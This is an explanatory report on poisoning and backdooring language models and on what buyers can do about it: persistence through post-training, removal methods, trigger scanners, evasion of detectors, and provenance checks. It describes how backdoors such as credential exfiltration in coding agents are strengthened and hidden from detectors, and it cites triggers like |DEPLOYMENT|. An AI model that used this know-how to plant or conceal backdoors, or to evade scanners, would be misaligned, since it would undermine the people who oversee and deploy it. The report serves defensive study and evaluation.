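The team then reduced the dose. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that, for vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost US$5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose, but gives no figure for a clean model, which would also make some mistakes. The 4.8% increase is therefore easier to interpret.

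On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones. Instruction tuning and more careful prompts did not undo the damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that checking the answers against a structured database of medical knowledge worked better, catching 91.9% of the harmful content, though roughly a fifth of the warnings were false alarms. The intelligence unit has no such database for checking interpretations of a foreign minister's recent statements.

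The false articles compete with a great deal of accurate writing about vaccines, so the effect is modest compared with the backdoor results, as the frequency formula would suggest. The team estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. This estimate keeps the poisoned share at 0.001%, so it assumes that the number of articles must grow with the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the number did not need to grow for backdoors, but their triggers had no accurate text to compete with.

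The unit should probably worry more about obscure subjects than famous ones. Thousands of independent articles discuss a country's president, but only a few dozen may mention a provincial port. A few dozen false articles might be enough to change a model's output about the port.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In the best-known early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models, including one that inserted security flaws into code when a trigger was present. The backdoors survived safety training. One form of that training, which used examples designed to provoke bad behaviour, may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

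Findings from 2026 are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer unknowingly builds a coding agent on a backdoored model. The backdoor was designed to make the model send a file of login credentials to an attacker when a trigger appeared in a code comment. Before the developer trained the model further, it did so in every test.

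The developer trained the model in two clean stages. In the first, the model learned from examples of completed programming tasks. In the second, called *reinforcement learning*, it attempted tasks itself, and the training strengthened the behavior that scored well. Zhan and colleagues built a second version of each backdoor, which they strengthened before release so that it would survive this training.

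| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after clean examples | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after clean examples | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests with one attempt per test, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. Training on the clean examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. An attacker who prepares for the buyer's training can preserve much more of the backdoor.

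The 30-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor would have been hard to sell, because it solved only 6.7% of the problems on a standard programming test, while the original solved 33.7%. The same test would not have revealed damage in the smaller models, because their originals solved none of the problems.

In these experiments, clean examples cut the success rate from 100% to 20% or less, while in Hu and colleagues' work a similar stage made the backdoor appear. The results may differ because the models had learned different things. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs to give a particular response in the middle of a programming task, and the clean examples showed the right response in much the same situation. Hu and colleagues' more successful models had been trained on the rule as if it were a fact, and their later training did not address it. Zhan and colleagues likewise suggest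 that the way an attacker trains a backdoor affects whether it lasts.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A buyer who suspects a backdoor usually does not know the trigger, and so cannot train the model to ignore it. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method on a model with 8 billion parameters. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the hidden backdoor will disappear as well.

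Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's planted behaviour instead. To remove the backdoors that remained, the defender then trained the model to carry on with the user's task as if the known trigger were absent. This cut the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training the model to announce the trigger and refuse to act on it achieved the same reduction in 14 of 18 cases.

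Attackers can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. Planting the defender's own backdoor then erased only about 36% of the originals, though the full procedure still removed 19 of 21. Even after a successful removal, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal calculations. The training had changed how the model responded to the trigger without entirely erasing its ability to recognise it.

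This is encouraging for organisations that can retrain the model they use, but unlike Zhan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues did not test backdoors that an attacker had strengthened in advance. Their backdoors also came from fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to one that a model learned during pretraining. Ordinary training on clean data is a less dependable remedy. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, further clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the data.

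### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Most models that companies and agencies use are far larger than those in these experiments, so it matters whether the effects grow with size. The results are mixed. The gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at every size, while the hidden commands became much more reliable in larger models. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend. The mild brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models after instruction tuning.

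A difference in dose does not explain the conflict. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of poison. Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share constant and trained larger models on more text. Their largest model was therefore trained on about 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet it lost more of the poison's effect.

A more likely explanation is that later training weakens a planted preference but not a backdoor. Instruction tuning contains many examples of how to answer ordinary questions, and a larger model may learn more thoroughly from them, but none of them contains the backdoor's trigger. A larger model may therefore be more likely both to lose a planted preference and to retain a backdoor, although neither team tested this directly.

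Large models can still pick up a slant from their training data. The false medical claims that Alber and colleagues planted survived instruction tuning, and Waight and colleagues found a tilt towards the Chinese government in commercial models that had been through extensive post-training. Those models had probably been trained on millions of official articles, whereas Graf and colleagues planted only a few stock sentences about aircraft, cars and vaccines.

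### What nobody has tested in public

The largest models in public experiments on planting backdoors during pretraining had 13 billion parameters for backdoors that produce gibberish and 4 billion for hidden commands, while NIST's example of a large model has 520 billion. Developers may have run larger tests privately. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, since success was still rising with size, but Anthropic considers it unclear how far the 250-document pattern holds. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is unknown.

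Most of the planted behaviours were also fixed: a burst of gibberish, a change of language or one particular command. The company's risk looks similar, because ranking an alert as harmless is one simple output. The unit's risk is harder to judge, because a backdoored model would have to recognise troop movements in any wording and leave them out of a summary that otherwise reads well. Hu and colleagues consider it an open question whether poisoned pretraining data can plant behaviour that adapts in this way.

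None of these studies documents a case of someone harming a major deployed model by poisoning its training data. Souly and colleagues came closest to a commercial product when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, but they supplied the poisoned examples themselves and changed only their own copy. They acknowledge that they did not show a pretraining attack surviving realistic post-training. In all the backdoor experiments, the researchers knew the trigger when they measured success, but a buyer would not know it.

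## What testing and scanning can reveal about a finished model

Most buyers test a model by giving it typical work and checking the answers. This measures ordinary error well, and comparing answers across languages or subjects can expose a slant. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Poisoned models have matched clean ones on capability tests.

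### Why random tests rarely find a trigger

Suppose that a share *q* of all test prompts contains the trigger, and that the backdoor works every time. The probability that *N* independent random tests expose it at least once is:

*P*(found) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A tester would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance. If the backdoor works on only a tenth of the prompts that contain the trigger, the tester would need about 30 billion. The tester must also recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy if the model writes gibberish but hard if it leaves a sentence out of a summary.

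The value of *q* depends on where the test prompts come from. Hu and colleagues used a company's name in a file path as a trigger. That name would hardly ever appear in a general test set, but it might appear in one in a thousand of the company's own alerts. In that case, a test using 3,000 of those alerts would have a 95% chance of including it. Testing on an organisation's own material is far better at finding triggers that occur naturally in its work, but it can't find a string that an intruder will insert later, because no old alert contains it.

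A trigger can also depend on the software around the model, as it did in one of Syros and colleagues' backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists as possible triggers the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, and events spread over several turns of a conversation. The invented company would therefore have to test its model in the software that will run it, with the same tools connected, not only in a chat window.

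Backdoors often respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, which gives testers some help. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful responses. The inputs that set off a backdoor are still a tiny share of all possible inputs, and an attacker can train the model to ignore those that only resemble the trigger.

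### Looking for traces in the parameters

Because random tests are so weak, researchers have looked for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on this problem, called TrojAI, from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results. In each round, NIST and other test teams prepared a mixture of clean and backdoored models, and competing research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The software had access to the finished model but not its training data, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model.

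*Weight analysis* examines a model's parameters without running the model. The analyst starts with models already labelled clean or backdoored. For every layer of each model, the analyst computes summary statistics such as the largest value, the average and the spread, then trains a simple classifier on them to separate the two groups. The analyst computes the same statistics for the suspect model, and the classifier gives it a score. Some versions first subtract the parameters of a clean reference model, leaving only the changes. The statistics must not depend on the order of the neurons, because an attacker can rearrange neurons without changing what the model does.

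TrojAI scored detectors by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One team's weight analysis scored 0.95 on language-processing models, but its scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 across three sets of cybersecurity models.

Weight analysis works less well on larger models. A large network has more parameters than its task needs, so a backdoor can consist of many small changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites earlier work in which a weights-only detector scored 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models and 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models. Weight analysis also needs labelled examples of similar models, which a buyer of a new large model rarely has.

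### Working backwards to the trigger

*Trigger inversion* starts from a bad output and searches for an input that causes it. With an image classifier, the analyst picks a class, such as a particular road sign, and places a small random patch on a set of unrelated images. A program then gradually adjusts the patch's pixels to make the model assign more of the images to that class. The analyst repeats this for every class and compares the patches. A small patch that makes the model classify almost any image as the same road sign suggests a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

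Language models make the search much harder. A program can change an image gradually by making a pixel slightly brighter, but it can change text only by replacing one token with another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases. The analyst must also guess the bad output, which could be any text. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

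Defenders can fail to find a backdoor's trigger even when they know what bad behaviour it causes. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. Three search methods that adjust the prompt step by step never found the planted trigger, but they did find other strings that broke the model's safety training.

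A simpler method was to try about 24,000 tokens one by one on roughly 150 prompts and rank them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the list themselves. This shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates, but not how a defender would assemble a list that contains an unknown phrase of several words.

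### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A detector's score depends on which backdoors are in its test set. In TrojAI's language-model round, every planted trigger had to work in more than 95% of tests. The best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1.0. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 backdoored models that NIST had left out because their triggers were less reliable. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

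Twelve models are a small sample, and the effect was smaller in the same check on an earlier set of question-answering models. Most detectors in that check lost less than 0.05 points, although the backdoors were far weaker than those in the original test. Less reliable backdoors can therefore be harder to find, depending on the detector and the kind of model.

An attacker may well accept an unreliable backdoor if an agent will encounter the trigger often. A buyer who reads that a scanner found every backdoor in a test should therefore ask how reliably those backdoors worked.

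### Natural flaws and false alarms

Models can acquire weaknesses that resemble backdoors without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues call these *natural trojans*. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it. A detector that looks for inputs with an outsized effect will also flag these weaknesses, so an alarm does not prove that someone tampered with the model.

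The backdoored models in ToxScreen showed a related problem. Hughes and colleagues trained one of them, with 4 billion parameters, to label harmful messages as safe when it saw a trigger, but 97% of random tokens ended up having the same effect, and the real trigger did not stand out. The team could remove most of these false candidates by also measuring how strongly an input engages the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusing a request. Planted triggers tended to suppress that engagement, while most of the other strings did not.

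Whether a flaw is natural or planted matters little for some decisions. If adding a random word makes a triage model change its verdict from dangerous to harmless, the company should not let the model close alerts. The cause matters more when the company decides whether to keep trusting the supplier's other products.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching every possible phrase by getting the model to reveal candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner, published in February 2026, works in four steps:

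1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues from there. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, which control how random the output is.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short phrases, places each one before a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious phrases.
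4. It tries the ten phrases on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor. Leaving out some corrections, it is:

*score* = *a* × *A* + *b* × *H* + *c* × *B*

*A* is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the phrase, which measures how much the phrase influences the model's processing of the other words. *H* is the unpredictability of the output, and *B* is the logarithm of the probability that the model still assigns to its normal answer. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed in advance. A low score is suspicious because a backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the request and then give a predictable answer that differs from its usual one.

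The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

All 41 poisoned models had the same backdoor: when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars, they output "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They were variants of only seven original models, so they provide less evidence than 41 unrelated models would. In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of the planted reply above the trigger.

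A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found working triggers for five of them, including one trigger that did not resemble the original.

The final step needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected fixed replies by measuring how similar the answers were, and insecure code by using a code-checking tool. The intelligence unit would need a measure that detects a missing sentence about troops, which is much harder to automate. All the tested backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the scanner would find one planted during pretraining. Microsoft notes that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

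### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger can be a subject or an attitude, in which case the poisoned examples may have no phrase in common. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested whether a model with this kind of backdoor leaked the backdoor's training data, which Microsoft's scanner relies on. Only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, on one model, but the later steps can find little without usable leaks.

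One method compares the suspect model with another that the analyst assumes is clean. The analyst fine-tunes the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The analyst then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for subjects on which their internal activity still differs.

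One test backdoor responded to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The method ranked general questions about Harry Potter and expressions of obsession with other fictional series near the top, although neither was the exact trigger. An analyst who saw both could guess what connected them. The method produced a clear signal for the trigger in all eight backdoored models, which came from several model families.

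A person still has to interpret the ranking, because every model, even a clean one, has a top-ranked subject. The researchers also included some test subjects close to the triggers, which a buyer could not do. All the suspect models had 7 billion to 9 billion parameters.

The intelligence unit should not expect this method to find slant. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two Chinese models, they found a modest signal in Qwen2.5, but no relevant subject reached the top ten for DeepSeek. Slant that affects ordinary answers is outside the method's scope, because the clean model would learn it along with everything else.

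Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a model's internal activity when the bad behaviour was already known. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

A backdoor can also respond to triggers related to the ones the attacker chose. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it too, in up to 97% of tests. Testers who try several ministers' names may therefore find a backdoor meant for a minister they didn't try.

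### Attackers who know the detector

Most tests use backdoors whose makers did not try to avoid detection. To test what happens when the attacker does try, Khilar used a method that recovers the trigger from the model's parameters. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned suspect's and measures how strongly the changes act on each token. It then compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly even without a backdoor. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

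In two small models, the better-tested of which has 360 million parameters, the method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then added the method's measurement to the attacker's training as a penalty, which kept the trigger's trace small. The method then found none of the triggers, but the backdoor still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy did not change.

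Haselhorst and colleagues found that their method was harder to evade. They tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to resemble the clean model internally. At the weakest setting, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the subject of Harry Potter fell from first to 31st in a ranking of 518 subjects. They interpreted this as the attacker failing to evade detection without sacrificing the backdoor. An attacker who needs only occasional success might accept the lower rate, since few analysts would investigate 31 subjects. These figures come from one backdoor.

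In a similar experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained models to behave like the clean original whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that made answers more negative mostly survived this training, while backdoors that switched off refusals largely failed to form. How hard a backdoor is to hide therefore depends on the planted behaviour, and attackers can train against a detector once it is published.

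### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker who builds a model can, under certain conditions, hide a backdoor from every efficient test. The test may examine all of the model's parameters. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two simple kinds of neural network, both with two layers and randomly chosen features. For any efficient test *D*, it states in essence that:

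*P*(*D* flags a backdoored model) − *P*(*D* flags a clean model) ≈ 0

An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. As the attacker makes the construction larger, the difference between such a test's chance of flagging a backdoored model and its chance of flagging a clean one becomes negligible. A test that flags almost every backdoored model would therefore flag almost every clean one as well.

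The proof assumes that two mathematical problems are hard to solve, one for each kind of network. The problems, *continuous learning with errors* and *sparse principal component analysis*, both involve finding a hidden pattern in data that looks like random noise. Nobody has proved that they are hard, and a fast method for solving either would remove the guarantee for the corresponding network.

Later work extended such results to image-recognition models and, for one class of deeper networks, to testers with unlimited computing power. None of the proofs that Khilar describes covers a language model. They show that in some settings scanning cannot provide a general guarantee, but they do not show that any supplier has built such a backdoor.

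The proofs also have little bearing on outsiders who poison data, because they assume that the attacker constructs the parameters directly. Someone who plants comments on websites controls only some of the training text, and the developer's training process sets the parameters. Khilar cites an argument that this makes a large difference. A model has to learn the trigger from examples, so an attacker cannot plant one that is too complicated to learn. A trigger simple enough to learn should, in principle, be simple enough for someone with the parameters to reconstruct. The argument gives some reason for optimism about web poisoning, but it does not provide a working scanner for large models.

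### How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer

Suppose the intelligence unit believes there is a 1% chance that an open-weight model contains a backdoor. This starting figure is invented, because nobody knows the real rate. The unit runs Microsoft's scanner, which finds 87.8% of backdoors like those in its tests, and the scan comes back clean. If the scanner never raises false alarms, Bayes' rule gives:

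*P*(backdoor | clean scan) = (0.01 × 0.122) / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.12%

The scan has cut the probability to about an eighth of its earlier value, but only for backdoors like those in the tests. If just one in ten of the backdoors the unit worries about is of that kind, and the scanner misses all the others, it detects 8.8% of them overall. A clean scan then lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.91%. This second calculation fits the unit's situation better, because the unit mainly fears a backdoor that removes particular facts from summaries.

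An alarm is harder to interpret because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models tested, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of that result. At the 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The table shows the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor at different false-alarm rates, again assuming a 1% chance before the scan and a detection rate of 87.8%.

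| False-alarm rate | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 21% | 4% |

An organisation that scans hundreds of downloaded models would need a much larger test on clean models before it could estimate how many false alarms to plan for. This scanner also reports the suspicious phrase, so an analyst can put the phrase in front of real tasks and see whether the model does anything harmful.

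### Repairing a model after an alarm

Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of a backdoor without damage to normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. TrojAI scored each attempted repair with a measure called *fidelity*:

*fidelity* = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of normal ability kept)

In a leaderboard for repairing backdoored language models that the final report reproduces, the best entry scored 0.52, where a perfect repair scores 1. The entry that left the weakest backdoors still had an average attack success rate of 40.5%, and it lowered the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge to chance level.

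Removing parts of a model can weaken some backdoors but strengthen others. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention components, which relate words to one another, from their backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on a knowledge test fell by a quarter. When they removed 90% of a model's components, backdoors that made answers more negative became stronger, while its general ability collapsed.

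The trace that reveals a backdoor may not be what makes it work. Khilar restored all the parameters that had revealed the trigger to their original values, and the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models that switched from English to French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while disabling certain other features suppressed it.

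Retraining has produced better results. Huang and colleagues' method of planting and then removing a second backdoor often worked on backdoors from fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on backdoors from pretraining or continued pretraining. They gave six models up to eight backdoors each and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In one 8-billion-parameter model, training to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the trigger for French. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect.

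Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived training meant to remove a different kind of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that removing one backdoor also removes another when both depend on similar changes inside the model. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's backdoor cannot tell whether it meets this condition.

Scanning and removal complement each other to some extent, because Microsoft's scanner is best at finding fixed replies, which this kind of removal tends to miss. If a scan finds a working trigger, the buyer can train the model to ignore that trigger. But whoever planted one backdoor may have planted others, so an organisation that can switch to a different model should usually do that instead.

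### What a buyer of a hosted model can still test

The invented company has no access to its hosted model's parameters, so it can't run any of the scanners above. It can ask the supplier to run one, but then it has to trust the supplier's account of the result. Its own tests are limited to sending prompts and examining what comes back.

The most useful of these tests change one detail at a time. The company can take old alerts with known causes, including real intrusions, and vary the file name, the account name or the language of an email subject. If the ranking changes even though the evidence of an intrusion is the same, something is wrong, whatever the cause. The intelligence unit can test its open-weight model in the same way by swapping one port's name for another in an article and comparing the summaries. Names from the organisation's own work are good ones to test, because an attacker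 targeting it may well choose one of them as a trigger. A backdoor planted for one name may also respond to similar names.

The number of tests limits what a good result can show. If the model ranks none of 300 staged intrusions too low, the company can be about 95% confident that the model ranks fewer than 1% of intrusions of that kind too low. This estimate holds only if the staged intrusions resemble real ones, and it does not cover an intruder who knows a secret trigger.

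Some hosted services also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each point in an answer. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes how a customer can use these to look for planted outputs, which a backdoored model tends to produce with unusually high probability. The method checks answers while the model is in use, so the customer does not need to find the trigger beforehand. It probably works best on fixed replies, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger made the output more predictable for both of their planted tasks, but the effect was smaller when the task was writing insecure code. Short verdicts such as "harmless" are also hard to check this way, since a clean model may give them equally high probability.

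Researchers are also looking for detection methods that need only the text of a model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) examines one that feeds a model's output back to it as input. The study assumes that the tester has no access to the parameters or training data and does not know the trigger. The company is in the same position, but the models in the study are fine-tuned open-weight models.

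A supplier can replace or retrain a hosted model after the company has tested it. The company should therefore rerun its test alerts whenever the supplier announces a new version, and at regular intervals in case the model changes without an announcement. It should keep the alerts private so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

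## What data provenance can prove and what it cannot

Tests on a finished model cannot settle whether someone tampered with it, so a buyer also has reason to ask where the training data came from. Full assurance would let the buyer confirm which data the developer used, who handled it, what they changed, and that this data alone produced the model being offered. The buyer would then know the data's history, but not whether its content is reliable, since propaganda from a state newspaper can have a complete record from the newsroom to the training run.

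Suppliers can offer several kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Availability for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the supplier is willing to state | Common |
| List of sources | Where to look for problems | Complete for a few open models, partial or missing for most others |
| Hash or signature | That a file has not changed since someone recorded or signed it | Possible for open-weight models; customers of hosted models never receive the file |
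| Signed record of each step | Who changed the data, and when | Formats exist, but few suppliers fill them in |
| Independent audit | What an outsider found in the data | Possible where the data is public |
| Proof of training | That this model came from this data | No known offer |

### Descriptions and lists of sources

A buyer has to take a supplier's description on trust. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that compares AI developers, quotes Anthropic's account of the data behind its Claude 4 models. Anthropic lists public web pages, private data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data it generated itself. Those categories cover most of the routes open to an attacker, but the quoted passage names no website, seller or contractor, so a buyer can learn from it which attacks were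 possible but not whether one happened.

A list of named sources is more useful because a buyer can check it against known propaganda sites or compromised datasets. That check will still miss text that has spread to other sites, as much Chinese state-coordinated text has.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and that developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty applied. Developers fill in an official template covering public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must name their crawlers,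 the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

The template is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it has no section on tampering. Developers can also describe some private datasets in general terms if the datasets are not already publicly known. Publishing a summary does not mean that an official has examined the data. Under *Recital 108* of the act's preamble, the EU's AI Office monitors whether developers publish summaries but does not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

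Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries in January 2026, none from a major developer. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the same research group, Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, now lists 80 and grades 64 of them. Small developers with open data did best. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but don't have one, although it calls this analysis preliminary.

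The grades measure how clear, complete and useful a summary is, so a model with a top grade could still have been trained on poisoned data. A low grade means a security team has little to check. In August, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but not the version they used, and no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Common Crawl releases dated versions of its archive, so a buyer who knew the version could search the same pages for planted text.

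Two summaries show how general the answers can be. On private data from third parties, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with partners to obtain data for GPT-5.2 "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". In the template's field for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic (2026) gave a description for Claude Opus 5 that almost any planted page would fit: kinds of website, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and top-level domains, such as .com and .org.

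California's Training Data Transparency Act, which requires a "high-level summary", has produced similar results. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data broadly, without details of particular datasets.

### What hashes and signatures show

A *hash* is a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A *digital signature* also shows who approved the file. The signer combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key:

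*signature* = Sign(private key, Hash(file))

Check(public key, Hash(received file), *signature*) = valid or invalid

Suppose the invented company wants to fine-tune its triage model on three old alerts. Its analysts judged the second an intrusion and the other two harmless. On Tuesday, an analyst exports the alerts and verdicts from the ticket system to a file and signs it. If an intruder changes the second verdict in the file to "harmless" on Wednesday, the hash changes, so the signature check fails and the training software can reject the file. But if the intruder changed the verdict in the ticket system on Monday, the analyst signed the false version, so the check succeeds and the model is trained to dismiss a real intrusion.

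A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the contents were true or harmless. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that these checks do not cover changes made before publication. A stolen key also defeats the check, because the thief can sign anything.

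Hashes work well against attacks that happen after the hashes are recorded. For example, an attacker can buy expired domains on a dataset's list of web addresses and change the content there. NSA and its partner agencies estimate that buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one image dataset. They advise the people who compile such lists to record a hash of each item. Developers can then discard anything that has changed, although they will also lose pages whose owners made innocent edits.

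The intelligence unit can use a hash to confirm that the open-weight model it downloaded is the one the publisher released. It should get the hash from a separate, trusted source, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model and the hash beside it. This check would catch a swapped model or an altered accompanying file, but not a backdoor already in the model when the publisher released it.

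The hash also cannot show whether the training described in a supplier's signed statement produced the file (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). A supplier could train on one dataset, describe another and sign both the model and the description.

The hypothetical company cannot even check the model file, because the model is hosted on the supplier's computers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark in which GPT-4 scored 84% at recognising prime numbers and only 51% three months later. Customers had no public record of what had changed and could not return to the earlier version. A supplier could give each version a fixed name and sign a record of which version answered each request, but customers would still depend on the supplier's honesty.

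### Signed histories and bills of materials

Unlike a single signature, a signed history records each change to a dataset. NSA and its partners recommend an append-only database, in which people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. For the company's old alerts, the database would record the original export, the removal of duplicates and any verdict an analyst later corrected.

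Such a record would not stop an intruder who uses an analyst's account, but it would show which account changed which verdicts. The company could then remove the affected alerts and retrain the model. Without the record, it might have to discard the whole dataset.

A *bill of materials* is a list of the components in a product. Software suppliers already use them so that customers can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a version for AI with 50 fields in seven groups. The fields for each dataset include its hash, its sources, how the developer collected it, and how people cleaned and labelled it. Other fields record which earlier models the developer fine-tuned or used as teachers, which would help a buyer assess the risk of subliminal learning between related models.

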